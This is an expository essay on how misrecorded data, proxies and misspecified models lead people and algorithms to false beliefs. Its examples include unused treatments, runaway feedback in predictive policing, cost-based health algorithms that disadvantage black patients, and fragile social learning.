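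If nobody takes an action, there must be some belief about its results that makes it look no better, in any circumstances, than what people already do. The belief can be false, but it has to give every outcome at least a small probability. An action can't stay unused if people would take it even when expecting the worst from it.

Very few errors are enough to create a discouraging belief. In his proof, Clyde takes a tiny share of the records that show a bad outcome and mislabels them as records of the unused action. Since hardly anyone takes that action, the mislabeled records make up nearly all the evidence about it. Every outcome in the data can still be correct, because the errors are only in which action was recorded.

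The conditions allow seriously false beliefs only about actions that nobody takes, which explains the link to self-confirming equilibrium in Clyde's published article. A doctor who reads the register knows almost as little about the new drug as the commuter knows about the river road, but she may be less likely to notice her ignorance because she has a column of figures that seems to support her belief.

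### Stakes at which inaction can persist

Clyde applies the second theorem to a simpler police model, in which a leader chooses whether to hire officers. The cost of crime, s, is zero in half the cities and the same positive value in the rest. The outcome y equals 1 with probability β, which is above one half, if the leader hires, and with probability 1 − β if she doesn't. The draft describes y = 1 as high crime, but the example makes sense only if it means low crime.

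Her payoff is s(x + y) − x, where x is 1 if she hires and 0 if she doesn't. Hiring costs her 1 and low crime is worth s. Hiring is also worth s in itself, perhaps because residents feel safer when they see more police.

Suppose β is 0.8. Where crime is costly, the leader gets 1.8s − 1 on average if she hires and 0.2s if she doesn't, so she should hire if s is above 0.625. But if no leader hires, she could hold the most discouraging belief about hiring, which is that crime is never low afterwards. Hiring would then seem to give s − 1, which beats 0.2s only if s is above 1.25. Inaction can therefore persist at any stake between 0.625 and 1.25, however rare the errors are. At a stake of 1, the leader gets 0.2 by not hiring, a quarter of the 0.8 that hiring would give her.

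The upper part of this range depends on Clyde's assumption that mistakes occur only in the records of cities with high crime, so that the data sometimes list a city that hired nobody and had high crime as one that hired. If the mistakes occur at random instead, 20% of the misfiled cities have low crime, the same as other cities that didn't hire. Leaders then conclude that police make no difference to crime. Hiring seems to give 1.2s − 1, which is more than the 0.2s from not hiring if s is above 1. Random errors therefore keep leaders from hiring only at stakes between 0.625 and 1.

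A little accidental hiring removes the trap here too. If the stake is 0.9 and 1% of records are wrong at random, leaders will want to hire once more than about 0.23% of cities have hired by accident. (These calculations for random errors are not in the draft, but they follow from its equations.)

### Exact records and the wrong model

People with accurate records will still reach wrong conclusions if they consider only wrong explanations. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014; final version 2016) studies agents who see their own actions exactly but whose model may be misspecified. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given her beliefs and, of the hypotheses she considers, believes only those that best fit the data her behaviour generates.

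Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an outcome y has true probability Q(y) after some action, and a hypothesis gives it probability H(y), the divergence is

the sum over all outcomes of Q(y) × ln[Q(y) ÷ H(y)]

It is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right, and large if the hypothesis gives a very low probability to something that often happens. Esponda and Pouzo average it over the agent's actions, giving more weight to those she takes more often, so her behaviour affects which hypothesis fits best. They prove that if the behaviour of such learners converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

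One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the instructor's comments have no effect. But the instructor believes a student would repeat the first performance if nobody commented on it.

Suppose he starts by praising above-average performances and criticising the rest. The students he criticises improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those he praises get worse by the same amount. He concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, so he begins to criticise some good performances as well. If this costs him twice the amount by which the performance exceeded the average, he ends up criticising about 81% of students. (Esponda and Pouzo leave the size of the cost open.)

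Full support wouldn't correct the instructor's mistake. Even if he occasionally praised a bad performance and criticised an excellent one, the students he criticised would still have performed worse on average beforehand. Clyde's first theorem guarantees correct beliefs because his agents accept whatever relation between actions and outcomes they find in the records, while the instructor considers only one kind of relation.

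A naive reader of proxies is also wrongly certain that each recorded action is the real one. Clyde explains why proxy equilibrium is still generally not a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo's agents observe their own actions and signals exactly. The hypothesis that records always match actions gives zero probability to a mismatch. Since mismatches do happen, the formula would divide by zero, and the hypothesis can't count as a best fit. The framework also doesn't allow for agents who work out their payoffs from a mismeasured outcome.

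The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily someone could detect them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that Berk–Nash beliefs only have to fit the data better than the alternatives, so they may still predict badly. If the instructor checked his predictions, he would find that the very best performers fall back further than he expects, whereas a doctor who checked her beliefs against the register would find a perfect match.

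### Mistakes that weaken their own evidence

People with exact records can also mistake a correlation for a cause, but feedback often limits the harm. In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler (2025) imagines parents who wonder whether chess would improve their children's maths. In fact, children like chess if and only if they are good at maths, and playing it has no effect on their maths. Being good at maths adds 1 to the payoff, and making a child go against his taste subtracts θ, where θ < 1.

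Suppose 10% of children like chess, and playing makes each of the other 90% worse off by θ = 0.8. If earlier parents let their children choose, every player is good at maths and nobody else is. The next parents conclude that chess is worth 1 and make every child play, which leaves children worse off by 0.72 on average. But once everyone plays, only 10% of players are good at maths, so chess no longer looks worthwhile for children who dislike it.

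In the steady state, out of 1,000 children, all 100 who like chess play it, and so do 25 of the 900 who don't. Of these 125 players, 80% are good at maths, compared with none of the other children, so chess seems worth exactly what it costs. The average loss is now only 0.02.

Spiegler proves that if a share γ of children like chess, the average loss in a steady state is at most γ(1 − γ), which can't exceed a quarter. Parents may control for different factors, comparing only children who are alike in those respects. The bound still holds if each longer list of controls contains all the shorter ones, and if the controls add no information about a child's maths once his taste for chess is known.

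If the lists aren't nested, the bound rises to γ or 1 − γ, whichever is larger. In the example this is 0.9 instead of 0.09. If the other factors can also affect the outcome directly, some cases have a steady state in which everybody goes against their own taste.

Another of Spiegler's examples shows how different controls can do this. Firms consider a costly step that has no effect on their success. Half of them look only at financial conditions and half only at technical ones. Suppose financial and technical conditions are each good half the time, independently of each other, and a firm succeeds only if both are good. Each firm takes the step when the conditions it looks at are good.

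A firm that checks its finances and finds them good compares itself with other firms in good financial condition. Of those, two thirds of the firms that took the step succeeded, and none of the rest did. The step seems to work, but the firms that took it include all those that also have good technology. As long as the step costs less than two thirds of the value of success, firms will keep taking it half the time. If the technical firms looked at nothing, the lists would be nested and no firm would take the step in the steady state.

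The chess parents act on their mistake, and their actions produce evidence against it. The coffee shop owners did the same when they opened at poor sites. But in the police trap, the mistake leads to inaction, which produces no evidence. In these models at least, feedback protects better against doing something useless than against neglecting something useful.

### Beliefs that never settle

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is one of the best-known learning methods that experiment automatically. A firm that uses it gives each hypothesis on a list a probability, draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. The firm then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and repeats. This works well if the truth is on the list. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study what happens if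 it isn't.

In one of their applications, a firm doesn't know the demand for its product. Suppose average sales at price p are really 15 − 2p, but the firm underestimates how much customers care about price. It thinks average sales are either 12 − p, which would make 6 the best price, or 8 − p, which would make 4 the best price.

At a price of 6, the hypotheses predict sales of 6 and 2. Actual sales average 3, which is closer to 2, so the data favour the hypothesis that recommends a price of 4. At a price of 4, the predictions are 8 and 4. Actual sales average 7, so the data favour the hypothesis that recommends 6. Charging either price produces evidence for charging the other, so the firm never settles on one. In the long run it charges each price half the time and earns 23 on average, while a firm that always charged 4 would earn 28.

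If the firm instead overestimates how much customers care about price, it can get stuck. Suppose average sales are really 15 − p and the hypotheses are 24 − 2p and 16 − 2p, which again recommend prices of 6 and 4. At a price of 6, sales average 9, closer to the prediction of 12 than to that of 4. At a price of 4, they average 11, closer to 8 than to 16. Each price now produces evidence for itself, so early luck decides which one the firm ends up charging for good. If it is 4, the firm earns 44 instead of 54, and further sales only make it more confident. (The numbers illustrate Dai and colleagues' formulas.)

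The firm's automatic experiments fail in both cases. If the firm gets stuck, they die out, and if it never settles, they continue forever without leading it to the better price. According to Dai and colleagues, a firm with more hypotheses is less likely to swing endlessly across the whole list and tends to settle on one or swing between a few. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) also cites a result by Fudenberg and Mudekereza that penalising complex models can stop some cycles of this kind.

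### Experimenting, checking and correcting

Deliberate experiments make a neglected action less rare. With errors in 1% of entries, the health service would have to give the new drug to 10% of patients before the register showed its cure rate as 75%. A trial with separate, carefully checked records would need far fewer patients, because a difference of 60 percentage points would be unmistakable with 100 patients on each drug.

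Treatments should be assigned at random. The instructor sees the effects of praise and criticism every day, but misjudges them because his comments depend on the first performance. If he tossed a coin to decide whom to praise and whom to criticise, the two groups' first performances would be equally good on average. Even with his wrong model, he would then find that his comments made no difference. The pricing firm needs to analyse its data differently. If it compared average revenue at the two prices in the first example, it would see 18 at a price of 6 and 28 at a price of 4.

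People can run an experiment without knowing much about the errors in existing records, but those who think an action is useless will see testing it as a waste. In Clyde's model, a leader who experimented would bear the whole loss herself, while only later leaders would learn from the result. A small trial may also fail to show what would happen if everyone adopted the action.

Another remedy is to check some entries, called a validation sample, against a more reliable source, such as pharmacy receipts. The choice of entries matters. Suppose 100 patients out of 100,000 get the new drug. A random check of 100 entries would find about one error, so the register would look very accurate. But the register lists 1,098 patients under the new drug, and 999 of those entries are wrong. A random check of 100 of these would find about 91 errors. By checking all 1,098, the health service could identify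 99 patients who really took the drug, about 79 of whom recovered.

Each validation check adds work, and someone needs access to the truth. A second imperfect record can sometimes substitute for the truth if its errors are unrelated to those in the first, as with the two police counts. If nobody has taken the new drug, checking can show that there is no evidence about it but can't supply any.

Modelling the error requires the fewest resources of any remedy but the most knowledge. If the health service knows that entries are wrong at random and how often, it can solve the earlier equation for the true cure rate. When half the patients get the new drug, the service can assume an error rate of 1.05% instead of the true 1% and still get a cure rate of 80%. When only 0.1% of patients get the drug, assuming 1.05% gives an impossible cure rate of 142%, and assuming 0.95% gives 60%. Nearly all the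 entries for the drug are mistakes in that case, so a small change in the assumed number of mistakes greatly changes the estimated number of real users. The correction also fails if the errors depend on the outcome, as they do in Clyde's police example.

Even a rough estimate of the error rate can help a doctor decide whether to trust the register. If 1.1% of entries list the new drug and about 1% of all entries are wrong, most of the patients recorded as taking it may never have taken it. She should then treat the drug as untested rather than ineffective.

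## Crime records and where to send patrols

Crime records can mislead a police department even when every entry is right, unlike the drug register, which misled doctors because some of its entries were wrong. Officers record some of the crimes they come across on patrol, so a district with many patrols will have more recorded crime than an equally dangerous district with few. If the department treats recorded crime as the true amount and assigns patrols to match, it will create more records in the places it already patrols heavily.

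Predictive policing programs use past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and departments send patrols where the forecasts are highest. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as drawing balls from an urn.

### Two districts and one patrol

Suppose a department has one patrol and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. A district with 60% of the recorded crimes therefore has a 60% chance of getting the patrol. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that district's colour. Ideally, each district's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

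Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, so each should get half the patrols, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first crime a patrol finds raises that district's chance of getting the next patrol from a half to two thirds, which makes the district more likely to supply the next record too. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the shares less, so the split settles down, but every split is equally likely in the long run. There is a one in five chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final split typically differs from half by about 11 percentage points. If the department instead chose the district by tossing a fair coin, its records would eventually show that the crime rates were equal.

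Now suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of its days in A and on 11% of its days in B. B has 52.4% of the crime, so it should get 52.4% of the patrols. Every ball is equally likely to be drawn, but a black ball leads to a new record 11% of the time and a red ball 10%. Chance aside, by the time A's records have grown by a factor of g, B's have grown by a factor of g¹·¹. B's share of the records therefore keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% with probability 1.

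If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, B's share of the patrols on the model's average path takes about 37 years to reach 60%, about 790 years to reach two thirds, and nearly 9 billion years to reach 90%. For decades, luck in the early records would matter about as much as the difference in crime.

The process is much faster if the department discards old records, as real forecasting programs do. Suppose it sends out 100 patrols a day, starts with an even split, and discards 1% of its records each day. B's share then reaches 90% in about six and a half years and 99% in about 14. These times follow from the model but aren't in the article. A district can also lose all its records this way, and then no patrol will ever go there to find a crime.

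### Weighting each discovery

The department can correct its records by giving less weight to crimes it finds in places it often patrols. Suppose it now sends the patrol to A 90% of the time. In 1,000 days it will find about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A looks about eight times as dangerous. Dividing each number by the chance that the patrol was there gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 11 ÷ 0.1 = 110 for B, which is the right ratio.

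Survey statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Ensign and colleagues use a version that discards records at random. When the patrol finds a crime, the department ignores it with a probability of 90% in A and 10% in B. In their simulations, the corrected urns approached the right split. The correction changes only the records that go into the forecasting program, not the program.

The method works only if every district has some chance of a patrol and the department knows that chance. If the department always patrols the places with the highest forecasts, the others have no chance, and no weight can make up for the missing records. If a district's chance is small, the department still gets little information about it. The 11 crimes recorded in B could easily have been 8 or 14, which would have changed the weighted figure from 110 to 80 or 140.

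The method also assumes that a patrol finds the same fraction of crime in every district. If officers in A search twice as many people as officers in B, the weighted records will make A look twice as dangerous as it is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries don't track the true crime rate. Their model also leaves out the possibility that patrols prevent crime.

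### When the public also reports crime

The public reports crimes in both districts whether or not a patrol is there. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and find that they weaken the feedback but don't remove it. The next table uses their formula to show where the split settles, assuming that the public reports crimes at the true rate. The Oakland rows use estimates of daily drug use in three areas of the city.

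| Districts | Correct share for the district with more crime | Share with discoveries only | Share with equal weight on discoveries and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland, two areas with the most recorded incidents | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland, area with the most recorded incidents and a random area | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

In the urn, giving unbiased reports half the weight is therefore enough to prevent a runaway, and the remaining error is small. Many police databases contain far more reports than discoveries. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures in which victims or witnesses supply about 80% of crime reports and officers on the scene about 6%. If discoveries had 6% of the weight in the first example, B would get 52.5% of the patrols,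 almost exactly the right share.

The urn model may overstate how well reports from the public prevent runaway feedback. Ensign and colleagues also ran one-year simulations with the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold forecasting software to American police departments. The algorithm assumes that each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crimes nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. It remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from the public, though it appeared to settle near the correct split of patrols when they discarded some of the crimes that patrols discovered. Reports also help much less with crimes that the public rarely reports, such as drug possession.

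### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

The best-known study of this feedback is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which looks at drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac needed a measure of drug use that didn't come from the police. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs.

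In the police records, drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. But estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which places it would have flagged. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. The simulated patrols didn't add anything to the records, so there was no feedback, and the algorithm was only reproducing the pattern of past arrests.

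A second simulation added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other places grew wider than in the first simulation. The 20% was an assumption about what officers might find, so the simulation shows how such an increase would affect the forecasts but not whether patrols in Oakland caused one.

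Critics questioned whether drug users' home addresses show where drug crimes happen. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The group also says, correctly, that the feedback result doesn't depend on these estimates. Extra discoveries in targeted places would distort even records that began as a fair sample.

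A more serious objection is that PredPol says its forecasts don't use drug offences or arrests. The Markup (2021) also points out that the Oakland study didn't involve any forecasts the company had delivered to police. The Markup later obtained such forecasts and analysed more than 5.9 million of them, covering dozens of American agencies (*The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software*, 2021). It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. These differences could come from feedback, biased reporting or real differences in crime.

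### What happened when police used the forecasts

A randomised trial in Los Angeles gives some evidence against the worst fears. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human analyst chose them on others, in random order. Officers didn't know which map they had. The patrols were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

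Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of days. The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly. Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third on the algorithm's days. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. The number of arrests per 100 crimes was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third:

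| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes in analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes in the algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The trial compared an algorithm with analysts who also had access to crime data, so both could have sent officers to the wrong places. Brantingham and colleagues say their results can't show whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The trial also didn't test for runaway feedback. The algorithm used crime reports, mostly from the public, and any effect of the patrols on those reports would have carried over between the days when the algorithm directed patrols and the days when the analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for forecasts based on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

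Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol, the company whose product they were testing. The R Street Institute notes in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* that several people who wrote the trial's first report, which covered the effect on crime, had a financial stake in the company.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured the effect of patrols more directly. She studied an unnamed American jurisdiction with over a million people, where police used PredPol. In November 2019 the software began to include two kinds of burglary in its daytime forecasts, which moved some of the boxes it told officers to patrol. It still calculated the old boxes but no longer sent them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare places with similar forecasts, only some of which the police had been told to patrol.

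Being on the patrol map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. If patrols prevent burglaries, the places they visit will look safer in later records, so the software will send patrols elsewhere. This limits the feedback, but the records will understate how dangerous those places would be without patrols. If patrols mainly uncover traffic offences, and the forecasts include those offences, each visit makes another more likely.

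Jabri's evidence on race is less reassuring than the Los Angeles trial's. The patrols affected arrests of black and white people differently, both for serious violent crime, where arrests of white people fell, and in traffic incidents, where there was some evidence that arrests of black people rose. The two studies address different questions, since Jabri estimated the effect of sending police to a box at all, while the Los Angeles trial changed only who chose the boxes.

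In a trial in Pittsburgh, patrols had little chance to add newly discovered crimes to the records. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols of places with high crime forecasts, while serious violent crime there fell by 24% to 34%. According to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports the trial, the researchers forecast offences whose reporting depends less than most on police presence. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that forecasts reduced crime, so departments can't count on this benefit.

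Recent work hasn't settled how strong the feedback is in practice. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models patrols in Baltimore, but it treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred and leaves out any effect of police on the crime rate. Its results, like those for Oakland, are simulated.

### Uneven reports from victims

Leaving out crimes that police discover themselves stops patrols from adding to the data, but victims' reports can be biased too. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated this problem in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using survey data from Bogotá. In the survey, about 10,000 people in 19 districts were asked whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told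 the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of those victims had reported it. In Kennedy, 13% of residents had been victims and 28% of them had reported it. That is about 23 reporting victims per 1,000 residents in Usaquén and 36 in Kennedy, so a ranking based on reports alone would wrongly place Kennedy above Usaquén.

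Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the survey, then removed the unreported ones. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest and had it choose the 50 squares, each a kilometre wide, with the highest predicted crime. On average, it chose 20% as many squares in Usaquén as it should have and 126% as many in Kennedy. In another district where few victims went to the police, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to choose it. A model trained on all the crimes chose about the right number in every district.

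Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of squares chosen there closer to the truth. But the model still often picked the wrong squares within a district, because the correction raised all of that district's predictions by the same factor, regardless of where the unreported crimes had happened. A finer correction would need separate surveys for hundreds of small areas.

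People who assign patrols without an algorithm may make the same mistake. A registered experiment, *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, is designed to test this. Participants are paid to patrol the neighbourhood with more crime, but they see only reported crimes, and reporting rates differ between neighbourhoods.

### Medical spending as a measure of illness

The bias in the Bogotá simulation doesn't depend on feedback, because the simulated patrols have no effect on crimes or reports. A well-documented case from American health care shows how much harm a proxy can do without feedback. Some programmes offer extra nurses and appointments to patients with complex needs, and hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find these patients. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the reasoning that sicker people need more care and so cost more.

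In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that threshold, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

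Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure, since people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings were consistent with the diagnoses. At the same score, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination.

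To estimate how many patients this affected, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the label, which is the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients ranked in the top 3% were black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, 26.7% were. The second algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. That loss matters if the aim is to save money, but much less if it is to help the sickest patients.

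This explanation doesn't depend on the algorithm's choices affecting later data. Costs would understate black patients' needs even if nobody acted on a score. Weighting records by past decisions, as in the urn, therefore wouldn't correct the error, and the hospital needed a better measure of illness instead.

Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, because they made the final decisions about most patients and could see more than the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap between those two figures.

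## Learning from people and sources one slightly misjudges

Other people's choices are also a proxy. A shopper who sees many people buying a new sweetener may conclude that they have reason to think it is safe. But people also buy sweeteners for their taste. To judge the sweetener's safety from its sales, she has to estimate other people's tastes, and her estimate may be slightly wrong.

In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (2019, published in *Econometrica* in 2020), Frick, Iijima and Ishii model people who see each other's choices accurately but are slightly wrong about each other's tastes. Even an arbitrarily small mistake of this kind can make the whole population certain of something false, just as tiny errors in the police records could hide the effect of hiring in Clyde's model.

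### What people see and what they infer

The model has a very large population. Each person has a fixed taste, θ, which only she knows, and tastes follow a distribution F. The true state, ω, which could be the safety of the sweetener, can take any value between two limits. At the start, each person receives one private signal about the state. In every later period, she decides whether to buy, then meets someone at random and sees what that person chose. She never finds out how her own choices turned out, as might happen with a product whose harm takes decades to appear.

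People who like the product more gain more from buying it, and everyone gains more if it is safer. So each state ω has a threshold taste, θ*(ω), above which people would buy if they knew the state.

Everyone believes that tastes follow a distribution F̂, and believes that everyone else agrees. Apart from this, people understand their situation and use Bayes' rule correctly. If F̂ equals F, they all learn the true state in the long run, because a person who has seen enough choices can infer the state from the share of buyers.

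Now suppose everyone has become certain that the state is w, rightly or wrongly. The share who buy is 1 − F(θ*(w)), while the share they expect is 1 − F̂(θ*(w)). What they see matches what they expect if

F(θ*(w)) = F̂(θ*(w))

The true state doesn't appear in this condition because, by this stage, the truth affects people's choices only through what they already believe.

If perceptions are correct, the condition holds for every w. People who wrongly thought the sweetener dangerous would see exactly as few buyers as they expected. The population reaches the truth because its early choices reflect private signals, but nothing would bring it back if it later drifted away. With even a small misperception, the two distributions agree at only a few points, or at none, so only a few beliefs can last. The effect is like slightly tilting a level table, so that a ball rolls to the edge instead of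 staying where it was put. Belief in the lowest or highest possible state can also last, because beliefs can't move beyond those states.

### A slightly shifted distribution of tastes

Suppose the sweetener's safety is a number between −1 and 1, and a person who knows that number buys the sweetener if her taste plus its safety is above zero. Tastes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but people believe the mean is 0.05. They then misjudge the share of people whose tastes fall in any given range by at most 2 percentage points.

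Suppose the true safety is 0.5 and the first buyers have good enough private evidence to act almost as if they knew it. About 69.1% of people buy. The next people to look at sales overestimate how favourable tastes are, so they would expect 70.9% to buy at a safety of 0.5. They would expect 69.1% at 0.45, so they conclude that the safety is 0.45. Sales then fall to 67.4%, which the next group interprets as a safety of 0.40.

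If people look only at the latest sales, their belief about safety falls by 0.05 each round. After 30 rounds everyone is certain that the safety is −1, and only 16% buy. That is still below the 17% they would expect, but their belief can't fall further because −1 is the lowest possible safety. If they overestimated the mean by only 0.01, their belief would still fall to −1, but it would take 150 rounds.

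Other small mistakes lead to other beliefs:

| What people believe about others' tastes | Final belief if true safety is 0.5 | Final belief if true safety is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean too high by 0.05 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean too low by 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread 5% too small | 0 | 0 |
| Spread 5% too large | 1 | −1 |

When people think tastes are more alike than they are, they treat every departure from an even split as weaker evidence than it is. Their estimate shrinks by 5% each round, until they are certain that the safety is 0. They then expect half the population to buy, and half does, so nothing they see contradicts them. If their believed mean were changed as well, they could settle on any other value. For instance, a believed mean of −0.025 with the same spread leads them to 0.5 whatever the truth is.

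Frick and colleagues prove this in general. For any possible state, some misperception arbitrarily close to the truth makes everyone certain of that state. Most misperceptions are less extreme, but they still divide the possible states into a few intervals and lead to the same belief throughout each interval. In the last row of the table, the belief is 1 whenever the true safety is above zero and −1 whenever it is below zero.

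### How long the slide takes

The 30 rounds in the example depend on people ignoring older choices. The people in the model keep everything they have seen, and the old observations hold their estimates back. With the mean wrong by 0.05, the belief then falls by only about 0.12 for every tenfold increase in the number of choices a person has seen. To fall by 1.5, it would need a ten-trillion-fold increase. If the mean were wrong by 0.5 instead, roughly a twentyfold increase would be enough. (These estimates follow from the model's equations but aren't taken from the article.)

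A tiny misperception is therefore dangerous mainly where people follow recent behaviour, as with fashions or market prices. If people have long memories, the result is a reason to worry more about moderate misperceptions than tiny ones.

In the fast version of the example, someone who stopped learning after one look at sales would be off by only 0.05, while someone who kept applying Bayes' rule would end up off by 1.5. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) make the general point in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that some departures from Bayes' rule can do better than the rule when the learner's model is wrong.

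Direct evidence would also stop the slide. If people received fresh test results every round and read each one as 0.05 too low, they would settle at 0.45. When one person learns from outside signals, a small mistake usually leads to a small error like this. Suppose instead that people read the tests correctly but combine them with other people's latest choices, which they still read as 0.05 too low. If the tests get half the weight, the belief again settles at 0.45. If they get a tenth, it settles at 0.05, so the error is large but stops growing.

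### Fewer possible answers

The slide also depends on there being many possible states. In the example, people could always explain slightly disappointing sales by a slightly lower safety. This changes if they know that the safety must be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. When they believe it is 0.5 and see 69.1% buying instead of the 70.9% they expected, a safety of 0 fits much worse, since they would then expect only 52% to buy. They attribute the small shortfall to chance and keep the right belief.

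With equally spaced answers, the population can tolerate an error in the mean of up to about half the gap between them, which is 0.25 with five answers but only 0.005 with 201. Frick and colleagues prove that people in their model likewise learn the truth with any finite number of states if their misperception is below some limit. They also prove that this limit shrinks to zero as the number of states grows.

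They draw a lesson for organisations that publish information, such as central banks and consumer protection agencies. A detailed announcement gives people more to learn from, but it can also make their learning more sensitive to mistakes about one another. A vague announcement may sometimes work better, although it keeps people from learning finer distinctions. Those may matter if, for example, the right dose of a drug depends on exactly how strong it is.

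### Why Bohren and Hauser find learning robust

Bohren and Hauser (2021) show in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* that, in their main model, anyone whose understanding of the signals and of other people is close enough to correct will learn the truth with probability 1. In this model, people act one after another, and each sees all the earlier choices and a private signal. There are only two possible states, and people agree about which signals and choices favour which state. Some people act on their own signals alone, and everyone who learns from others knows that such people exist.

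This works because some people decide independently. Suppose a tenth of the population do, and they buy the sweetener 75% of the time if it is safe and 25% if it is unsafe. Now suppose it is safe, but everyone else has become nearly certain that it is unsafe and has stopped buying. They expect 2.5% of the population to buy it, but 7.5% do. The unexpected purchases accumulate until the others no longer believe it is unsafe.

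People can still learn the truth if they are slightly wrong about others. If they think 12% of the population decide independently, they expect 3% to buy if the sweetener is unsafe and 9% if it is safe, and the actual figure of 7.5% still fits 9% better. Bohren and Hauser's criterion compares the fit of the two states using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the signals from one of their examples, it implies that the population is sure to learn the truth as long as people estimate the independent share at between about 5.5% and 16%. Their beliefs never settle if the estimate is lower, and if it is higher, they mistake too many copied choices for independent evidence and may become certain of the wrong answer.

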